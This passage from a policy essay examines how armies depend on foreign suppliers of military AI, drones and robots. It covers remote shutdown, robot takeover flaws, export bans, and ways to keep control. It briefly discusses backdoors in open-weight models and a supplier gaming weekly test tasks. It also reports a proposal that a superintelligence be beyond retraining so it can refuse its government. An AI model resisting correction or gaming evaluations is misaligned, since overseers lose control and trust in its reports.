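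The extent of such access varies by machine. In 2025 Oslo's transport authority, Ruter, examined a Chinese electric bus underground, where outside signals couldn't interfere. The manufacturer, Yutong, had remote access to the battery and power controls for updates and fault-finding. In theory it could have used this access to stop the bus, but not to drive it. The inspectors had found a possible means of denial and ruled out one form of redirection, which is more useful to a buyer than a general warning about Chinese technology.

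### Armed drones sold abroad

Armies that buy large armed drones usually get the aircraft, ground control stations, weapons and training, but seldom the source code. Sellers often announce "technology transfer" and local factories, as Turkey's Baykar did for Saudi Arabia in 2023 and General Atomics did for India in 2024, but they don't publish what the buyer's engineers may read or change. A local assembly line shortens repairs but doesn't give the buyer the knowledge to rewrite the flight software.

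The United States attaches the most conditions to drone sales. Under the export policy it published in 2015, buyers of armed drones had to agree to respect international law, accept monitoring, and not use the aircraft for unlawful surveillance or repression. France flew its first American Reapers over the Sahel and needed US permission to move them elsewhere. China attaches fewer public conditions, which is one reason Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others bought Chinese drones after the United States refused or delayed their requests.

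Those buyers still depended on their supplier, even with fewer conditions. By 2019 only one of Iraq's ten or more Chinese CH-4 drones was fit to fly, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, which blamed maintenance problems. Nobody reported that China had deliberately withheld anything, but the fleet failed much as it would have under an embargo.

A supplier can also be cut off by its own suppliers, so its buyers can depend on a government that isn't party to their contract. Canada suspended exports of the cameras on Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone in 2020, after Azerbaijan used the drone in its war with Armenia. It cancelled the export permits the next year. Turkey fitted a camera from the Turkish company Aselsan instead.

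A supplier may keep little control over a drone once the buyer can build it, as Israel's sales to Russia show. Around 2010, Israel agreed to let Russia assemble the Israeli Searcher surveillance drone under licence. Russian engineers gradually replaced the foreign parts and developed an armed version, the Forpost-R, which Russia used against Ukraine in 2022. If Israel had kept any means of stopping the drone, there is no sign that Israel used them.

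No public record shows a supplier remotely disabling an armed drone or ground robot that it had sold. Other machines have been disabled remotely. After Russian troops took farm vehicles from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol in 2022, the owners locked them remotely, and the thieves in Chechnya couldn't start them. Militaries keep failures secret, so the lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that no supplier has disabled an armed drone or robot. Too few export contracts for armed ground robots are public to show a pattern.

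An email from the private intelligence company Stratfor, which WikiLeaks released in 2012, claimed that Israel had given Russia the codes for the data links of drones it had sold to Georgia, in exchange for codes for air-defence missiles that Russia had sold to Iran. The claim came from an unnamed source, and nobody has confirmed it. If it is true, both suppliers betrayed their customers without having to operate the weapons themselves.

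### Bans and the evidence for them

American restrictions began with government purchases and have spread to the whole market. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices sold in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made drones. Its fact sheet (FCC, 2025) mentions attacks, surveillance and data theft, and adds that dependence on foreign drones undermines the American drone industry.

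The government followed with a rule on robots on 28 July 2026. It covers foreign-made ground robots, including those from allied countries, that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have sensors, a network connection and control software. The FCC (2026) quotes the government's reasoning that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans.

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the evidence the government cited for that warning: the Go1's remote-access service, the self-spreading flaw in newer Unitree robots, and a vulnerability that exposed thousands of household robots. These well-documented incidents show that outsiders could take over some foreign robots, but not that a foreign government did. They are weak grounds for a ban on every foreign manufacturer, since American robots can have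 flaws too.

The details suggest that industrial policy was at least as important as security. A maker that applies to the Pentagon for an exemption must disclose where its parts come from and who controls its software updates, which are both relevant to security. But it must also present a dated plan for moving production to the United States, according to *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026). Moving production would not fix a security flaw in a robot's wireless link.

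The rule also leaves large gaps. Models the FCC had already approved can stay on sale, and a waiver lets their makers continue sending certain software updates, so manufacturers keep their usual means of access to the machines. Purchases by the federal government are exempt, according to a separate FCC fact sheet (2026). The GUARD Act, part of the defence bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July, would forbid the Pentagon to buy humanoid robots from China and other adversaries. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) expects little practical effect, because existing rules already restrict such purchases.

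One of those rules is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, to which it added Unitree in June 2026 (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). Members of Congress had pressed for action a year earlier, when the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) sent a letter accusing Unitree of taking state money and contributing to defence research. These claims concern the company's connections and, even if they are right, don't show what its robots can do to their owners.

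DJI is on the same list and has challenged it in court. On 14 August 2026 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case because the lower court had looked only at the unclassified record. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) quotes the judges as finding "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The government may have good secret evidence, but an allied defence ministry can't assess it unless Washington shares it.

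China's foreign ministry said it "firmly opposed" the robot ban (CNA's *China accuses US of suppression over humanoid robot ban* (2026)) and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. Other countries' restrictions vary. India told makers of military drones in 2023 to stop using Chinese parts, and in early 2025 cancelled orders for 400 army drones that contained them. Australia's armed forces stopped using DJI drones in 2023. The European Union had no comparable ban on humanoids when Unitree showed the G1 in Berlin in September 2026.

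### From access to command

Inspectors have shown that strangers can take over single robots, and that one captured robot can infect others nearby. These findings are the strongest evidence so far for redirection in a physical machine, and they don't depend on hidden behaviour in a model, which is much harder to plant and trigger. Robots stored side by side in a depot would be especially vulnerable, because an attacker who reached one could, in principle, control them all overnight.

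An attacker could use only the captured machines that were switched on, charged, within reach of a signal and near something worth attacking. Suppose a foreign power secretly controls all 1,000 of an army's robots. If 40% are on and connected at the chosen moment, half of those have enough charge, and 60% of those with enough charge are close to a target, the attacker has 120 to work with. It would also need software that could find targets and coordinate the robots in possibly unfamiliar places. The published takeovers demonstrate control of the robot's onboard computer, but none involved a fleet carrying out a plan.

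The owner's soldiers could also jam the signal or shoot the first robots that misbehaved. An update that kept all 1,000 from starting would be far easier to carry out, since it would need no targets or coordination.

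## What buyers have done to keep control

An army that fears a hostile update or a sudden cut-off can try to do without the foreign supplier, or prepare so that losing the supplier does less damage. Governments use at least seven methods, often several at once, but none blocks all four kinds of control.

| Method | What it blocks or weakens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Building at home | Most control by a foreign company | Denial of imported chips and parts; poisoned training data |
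| Sharing development with allies | Control by governments outside the group | Control by whichever partner runs the code |
| Buying from several suppliers | Denial by one company | An order from a government that can bind them all; observation by more companies |
| Holding weights, source code and parts locally | Instant denial; most observation | Withholding of new versions; built-in restrictions; backdoors |
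| State-owned software around a replaceable model | Sudden refusal by one model; unnoticed slowdowns | Subtly slanted advice |
| Open-weight models | Denial of the current version; observation | Backdoors; built-in restrictions; an end to free releases |
| Human-operated reserves | Part of the harm from denial and redirection | Observation; slanted advice to commanders |

### Building at home

In April 2026 Germany ruled out Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon and several NATO members already used. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command, did not want outside companies handling German intelligence data. "I don't see that happening at all," he said, according to the defence news site Resilience Media. By September the military was assessing 30 AI tools for speeding up battlefield decisions. The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools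 for introduction from 2027* (2026) reports that Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full use in 2028.

Even if the project stays on schedule, Germany will have waited at least 20 months for a finished substitute after rejecting Maven. Most of the candidates are German. Palantir sells its functions as one system, but the separate tools Germany chooses will have to work with each other and with NATO's networks. The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* expects this integration, which comes after the selection, to be the difficult part.

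Poland decided the other way. On 27 November 2026 its defence ministry signed a five-year contract for Maven, which it calls Saturn. The minister put the price at about $300 million, according to Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026). Poland borders Russia and Belarus, so a long wait is riskier for it than for Germany. If war came in 2027, Poland would have a better tool than Germany, provided the United States was on its side.

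France's armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024, and had counted more than 400 uses for AI at various stages when it published *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. In December 2025 it awarded the French developer Mistral a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement also covers bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

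On 19 June 2026, a week after the US order against Anthropic's models, the French minister declared defence AI an essential security interest (Ministère des Armées, *L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). EU law lets member states set aside normal rules on open competition to protect such interests, so the declaration probably makes it easier to favour French companies.

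A system built at home can still depend on foreign companies. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, and France's Orange jointly won the contract for the French military's AI supercomputer, and the American chipmaker Nvidia has invested in the French AI company Mistral. ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) divides AI into infrastructure, models and applications, and argues that autonomy requires control of all three layers or uninterrupted access to them. Most of the new European defence companies work on applications.

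US investors supplied over a third of the nearly $9 billion invested in European defence technology companies in 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026). The Next Web reports that German companies received 90% of that year's record funding. If both figures describe the same market, Americans put at least $2 billion into German companies. A minority shareholder may influence whom a company sells to, or whether a foreign buyer can take it over, but it cannot switch off a customer's software.

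Few governments are attempting complete independence from the Americans, which Justin Bronk of RUSI said in *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025) would take "probably a decade of vast investment".

### Sharing development with allies

European armies want Ukraine's DELTA system, which no American company controls. It connects sensors, weapons and units from every branch of the armed forces. In November 2026 Germany said it would develop DELTA further with Ukraine and test it in its own forces (hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026)).

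ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* compares DELTA with Link 16, a NATO data standard from the 1990s. Under Link 16, a radar has to turn its echoes into a confirmed target before it can share anything, and it discards echoes it cannot identify. DELTA can take in raw data, so several faint echoes from different places may together reveal an aircraft that no single radar could confirm.

Britain has a similar arrangement for training data. On 24 August 2026 it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Ukraine gets British research and development in return.

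Joint projects tend to be slow. Galileo, Europe's equivalent of GPS, offered its first services in December 2016, eight years after the original target, and cost over €10 billion. Partners can also fall out. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo when it left the EU, which then refused it full access to the secure signal meant for governments and armed forces. Britain considered building its own satellite system for up to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020.

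France and Germany pledged to build a European alternative to Palantir together. German officials later worried that the French-led project would create a new dependency, according to The Next Web. France is much less likely than China to turn Germany's software against it, but could plausibly restrict exports or put its own requirements first.

### Buying from several suppliers

The Pentagon first tried to rely on a single cloud company, giving Microsoft a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2019. Amazon challenged the award in court. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, and in December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders worth up to $9 billion. The change took three years, much of it spent on the dispute over having only one winner.

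A system that uses several suppliers can still have a single weak point. The US Air Force's Cloud One runs on four cloud providers but combines command, logistics and personnel applications in one system, which intruders breached (DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026)). Using four providers protects a system against losing one of them, but not against flaws in whatever connects them.

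For a foreign army, the Pentagon's four companies would also count as one supplier in a dispute with Washington, because all four are under US jurisdiction. Switzerland's federal government spread its risk more widely in 2021, when it selected four American cloud companies and China's Alibaba for work worth up to 110 million francs. But that work was for civilian offices, and a European defence ministry could hardly give Alibaba its targeting data.

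Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term "hedging" for choosing different suppliers for different layers of an AI system. Japan, for example, uses American chips and cloud services but invests in its own Japanese-language models for government. Hedging requires engineers who can make unrelated products work together, and it may make every supplier's government suspicious, especially in defence. The paper recommends that governments reserve money and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance. This costs less than running two systems at once, but it helps only if the alternative can start before the crisis ends.

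### Holding the system locally

Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, chose foreign software but will run it on its own computers. Its new data-analysis platform, ArgonOS, comes from the French company ChapsVision and has no cloud connection for storage or AI functions, according to Resilience Media. ChapsVision therefore cannot shut the platform down by closing an account, and it would not normally see the agency's work. It could still withhold updates, and the agency cannot use AI functions too large for its computers.

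Possessing a weapon does not help much if a foreign government controls the data the weapon needs. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow cruise missiles, known in France as SCALP, but at first Ukraine could not use them against targets inside Russia. According to ECFR, the mission-planning software and data fell under American arms-export rules, so Washington had to approve such strikes.

ECFR sees a similar danger in the Government Reference Architecture, new American software for operating drones from different manufacturers. Developers at two European drone companies told ECFR that they could not see the source code for substantial parts of it, although it is nominally open source. The US Air Force manages the updates. Two companies are a small sample, and both might profit from a European rival to the software, but a defence ministry could easily check their claim by asking for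 the code.

Storing spare parts is simpler than maintaining software, but a ministry has to pay for the parts years before it needs them. It also has to own them, and Britain does not own the F-35 parts on its own base.

### State-owned software around a replaceable model

On 4 November 2026 the German AI company Helsing gave the German military's procurement office the source code of MissionOSBw, software for running combat missions (hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026)). The German state owns it. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes the software as the core of a project for uncrewed combat aircraft, and the code as a first release.

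With the code, Germany can hire another company to change the software, though engineers will learn little from reading it about any AI model that runs inside. The state also needs people who understand the code as well as Helsing's staff do. Australia, Canada and Britain keep 60 people in Florida to write F-35 mission data, which gives some idea of the permanent staffing required.

Software of this kind protects a buyer best when it holds whatever the army must still have if it loses access to a model, such as a commander's orders and the limits on where a drone may fire. Logs on the state's own computers would let investigators compare the model's inputs with its recommendations.

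The same software could catch a supplier that quietly makes a service worse. Suppose it gives a hosted model 500 test tasks every week, and the model usually gets 92% right. A drop to 90% could easily be due to chance, but a drop to 85% very probably would not be. The army would have to keep changing the tasks, or a dishonest supplier could learn to recognise them and answer only those well. The army also couldn't tell from a drop alone whether the supplier had acted on purpose.

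The US Marine Corps is looking at networks that would keep AI tools running without a connection to a central cloud. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) describes a product from the software company Ditto that can link devices over whatever connections a unit has. A foreign army that bought it would depend less on its cloud company but a little more on Ditto.

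### Open-weight models

Running an open-weight model on a closed network is the cheapest way to prevent a foreign supplier or its government from cutting off access or observing use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, described a military chatbot built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but neither Meta nor the US government could take the weights back.

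A European army that wanted the strongest open-weight models would now have to use Chinese ones. It could run them without sending any data to China, but it could not rule out a backdoor, and it might inherit flaws like those CrowdStrike measured in code written by DeepSeek. The risk depends heavily on the task. Mistranslating an intercepted message is less dangerous than misidentifying a tank, and officers can check a translation.

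The AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that the supply of open models will last. American developers struggle to earn money from models they give away. China may be publishing its models to take market share from American companies, and could stop once other countries depend on them. Leicht also thinks open models are about a generation behind the best closed ones, which is consistent with the British and American cyber tests of Kimi K3.

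An army could accept a weaker model from an ally. It could also keep a tested Chinese model in reserve for a few low-risk jobs, because it will not have time to test one after it loses access to its main model.

### Human-operated forces as a reserve

*Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) explains why troops should practise without their networks. It quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who says armed forces should assume that their communications will fail in some places.

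Practising without these systems can take little time. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring navigation by the stars in 1998 and brought back a few hours of instruction in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS. A few hours are enough to teach the principle, but not to make a ship's crew good at it.

Keeping whole units that can fight without AI costs far more. Finland can mobilise about 280,000 troops from a population of 5.6 million because most young men spend between 165 and 347 days in military service. It has done this since long before anyone worried about software suppliers, because of Russia, but it also gives Finland an army that no foreign company can disable. Finland has also ordered 64 F-35s, which reservists cannot replace. Human reserves work better for holding ground than for air defence or cyber defence, where machines act too quickly for people to take over.

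### The argument for importing the best AI

Leicht argues that most countries would lose more by giving up the best foreign AI than by depending on it. He says attackers will use stolen, open or jailbroken models, which would put a defender with weaker AI at an unacceptable disadvantage. He thinks attack and defence may be so closely matched that small differences between models decide who wins. He admits that all this is uncertain.

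He also does not think other countries can catch up with the United States and China. They have less capital, energy, talent and computing power, and their most ambitious projects would only match the capacity that America had a year earlier. He worries most about a national champion that fails slowly, because a government that has spent a few hundred million on one will keep waiting for results and may force its own offices to use inferior products in the meantime.

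He would rather have governments sign long-term agreements with foreign developers, providing data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. He separates three risks. A buyer needs the ability to switch developers in case prices rise, and computing capacity in many places in case of shortages. It cannot fully escape the risk of a complete cut-off, but it can run its most sensitive work in secure data centres at home. European allies could also keep a slightly weaker developer, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback.

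Leicht also co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so he has argued for this trade from both the buyer's and the seller's side. His case is strong for large general-purpose models, above all in cyber defence, but weaker for a drone's target-recognition software, which is small enough for many countries to train themselves.

He may also be too confident that exporters will avoid a cut-off, which he calls a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility. But Washington cut off every foreign user of two leading models in June 2026, and Poland still signed its contract with Palantir less than six months later.

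### Trading help for guarantees

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson also advises middle powers against trying to build the most advanced AI. He recommends that they demand the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces, in return for helping the United States compete with China.

He suggests several ways to make the promise last. A country could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, which would also strengthen the AI companies in their own disputes with Washington. It could also buy large stakes in those companies once they go public.

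These measures bind companies better than governments. A data centre outside Paris would still belong to an American company, and the June order applied to foreigners wherever they were. France could seize the building, but it would then have to run the models without the people who maintain them. Holding the building would be worth much more if the agreement also gave France a copy of the weights to use after a cut-off, which Washington would have to permit in advance.

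As a backstop, Davidson wants a future superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. He acknowledges that this guarantee would hold only if the Americans could not retrain or replace the system, which would mean giving an AI permanent power, and that other countries could hardly verify it. His smaller, more practical proposals are that allies could ask to see the rules governing AI used by the US government and argue that military AI should obey international law.

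Countries can also gain leverage by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, which Chatham House's paper calls specialising. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss. It recommends concentrating investment in one or two areas and giving governments the power to block such sales. The paper's other options are hedging, aligning with one superpower and sharing sovereignty with other middle powers.

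### The European debate

The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) argued that Europe's NATO members must be able to use military AI without the United States, including the advanced models that would coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. One reason is that Washington could cut off access. Another is that Europeans could end up operating systems that follow someone else's rules. European governments had assumed that American weapons would keep to the principles for responsible AI that the allies had agreed on, but Washington now puts speed first.

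American conduct in Ukraine has strengthened this view. Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, report that the United States again suspended intelligence cooperation, including early warnings of ballistic missiles, in October 2026. They compare a more European NATO, an EU defence union and a looser coalition that includes Ukraine, and expect some mixture of the three.

Others fear that Europe will pay twice for the same thing. *The Union, the Star and the Eagle* (Spatafora, 2026) lists concern about duplication among the structural limits on cooperation between the EU and NATO. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* identifies the greatest risk as an unmanaged separation of the two organisations' AI systems, which could leave allies less ready in a crisis. European and American companies could also lose business. By the German Marshall Fund's count, the five leading European defence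 start-ups have won eight contracts with the US government, and their five American counterparts have won six with European governments.

The complaint about waste is only partly right, because a second system provides a backup if the first one stops working. But the need for a backup justifies one European alternative, or perhaps two, rather than a dozen national systems that cannot exchange data.

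The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) proposes common software whose code every participating government can read. An independent multinational body would certify and distribute it, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of the Linux operating system. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the EU to build its own software with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine. It accepts that this would be expensive but gives no figure.

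Britain has so far tried to keep its options open. In September 2025 it signed a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for planning and targeting. Palantir might invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain under the deal (UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*). The company also promised up to 350 jobs, which a later government would put at risk by ending the partnership. In September 2026, a month after the agreement with Ukraine, Britain announced another AI partnership with the United States. Its latest defence plan allots over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

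A British parliamentary report called dependence on companies such as Palantir an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to ICDS, and the Dutch state secretary for defence has asked for a fully working alternative. Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to keep relying on American technology and recommend mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. Tinline (2026) is more optimistic. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, published in Chatham House's magazine, he argues that Britain can develop military AI without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. Bronk's estimate of a decade suggests that Britain would at least have to choose a few systems to control fully and accept dependence for the rest.

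### Testing a cut-off

A ministry could test its precautions by stopping one supplier's service during an exercise. It would first record a normal week in one headquarters or brigade: how many reports staff process, how long it takes to get from a sighting to an order, and how many aircraft and drones are ready to use.

Engineers would then block the supplier's servers, accounts and licence checks without warning the unit. After an hour, observers would note which systems still started, how long staff took to notice the problem, and how much of their normal work they could still do. For the next month, the unit would get no updates, parts or technicians from the supplier. It would train against a mock enemy that changed its radars and camouflage, to show how quickly the old data became less useful.

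An army can simulate a year without updates by running year-old software against current threats, since it cannot disable part of itself for that long. At the pace of progress in the British cyber tests, a year-old model would complete about 30% as many attack steps as a new one. Planners could calculate the supply of parts on paper, using wartime rates of use.

Performance need not get steadily worse after a force loses access to a foreign AI system. A hypothetical headquarters that normally checks 200 target reports a day might manage 60 a day an hour after the cutoff, 120 after a month with a local model, and 90 after a year as that model aged. In that case, it should first pay for a fallback that starts immediately, and then for a better local model.

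The ministry should repeat the exercise with every supplier that answers to the same government, because one order could stop them all. It should keep the results secret, because a supplier that saw them would learn how much pressure it could apply. The exercise would measure the effects of denial, and of restriction if engineers blocked only some functions, but it would reveal almost nothing about observation or redirection.

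Russia ran a similar test on a national scale in December 2019, though it did not involve a military supplier. It tested whether its internet could work without the rest of the world, and its communications ministry declared the test a success but published few details. Ukraine had an unplanned test during the Starshield slowdown of October 2026. Blenkin (2026) writes in *Becoming cyber-resilient* that recent worldwide computer outages also affected Australia's defence force and gave it useful chances to test its resilience.

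Many armies already practise with jammed radios and without GPS, which prepares them reasonably well for the first hour of a supplier cutoff. But jamming ends when a unit moves out of range or destroys the jammer, and the supplier's updates and parts keep arriving throughout. A ministry could use these drills to test its dependence on the supplier by keeping the supplier's servers blocked after the jamming stops.
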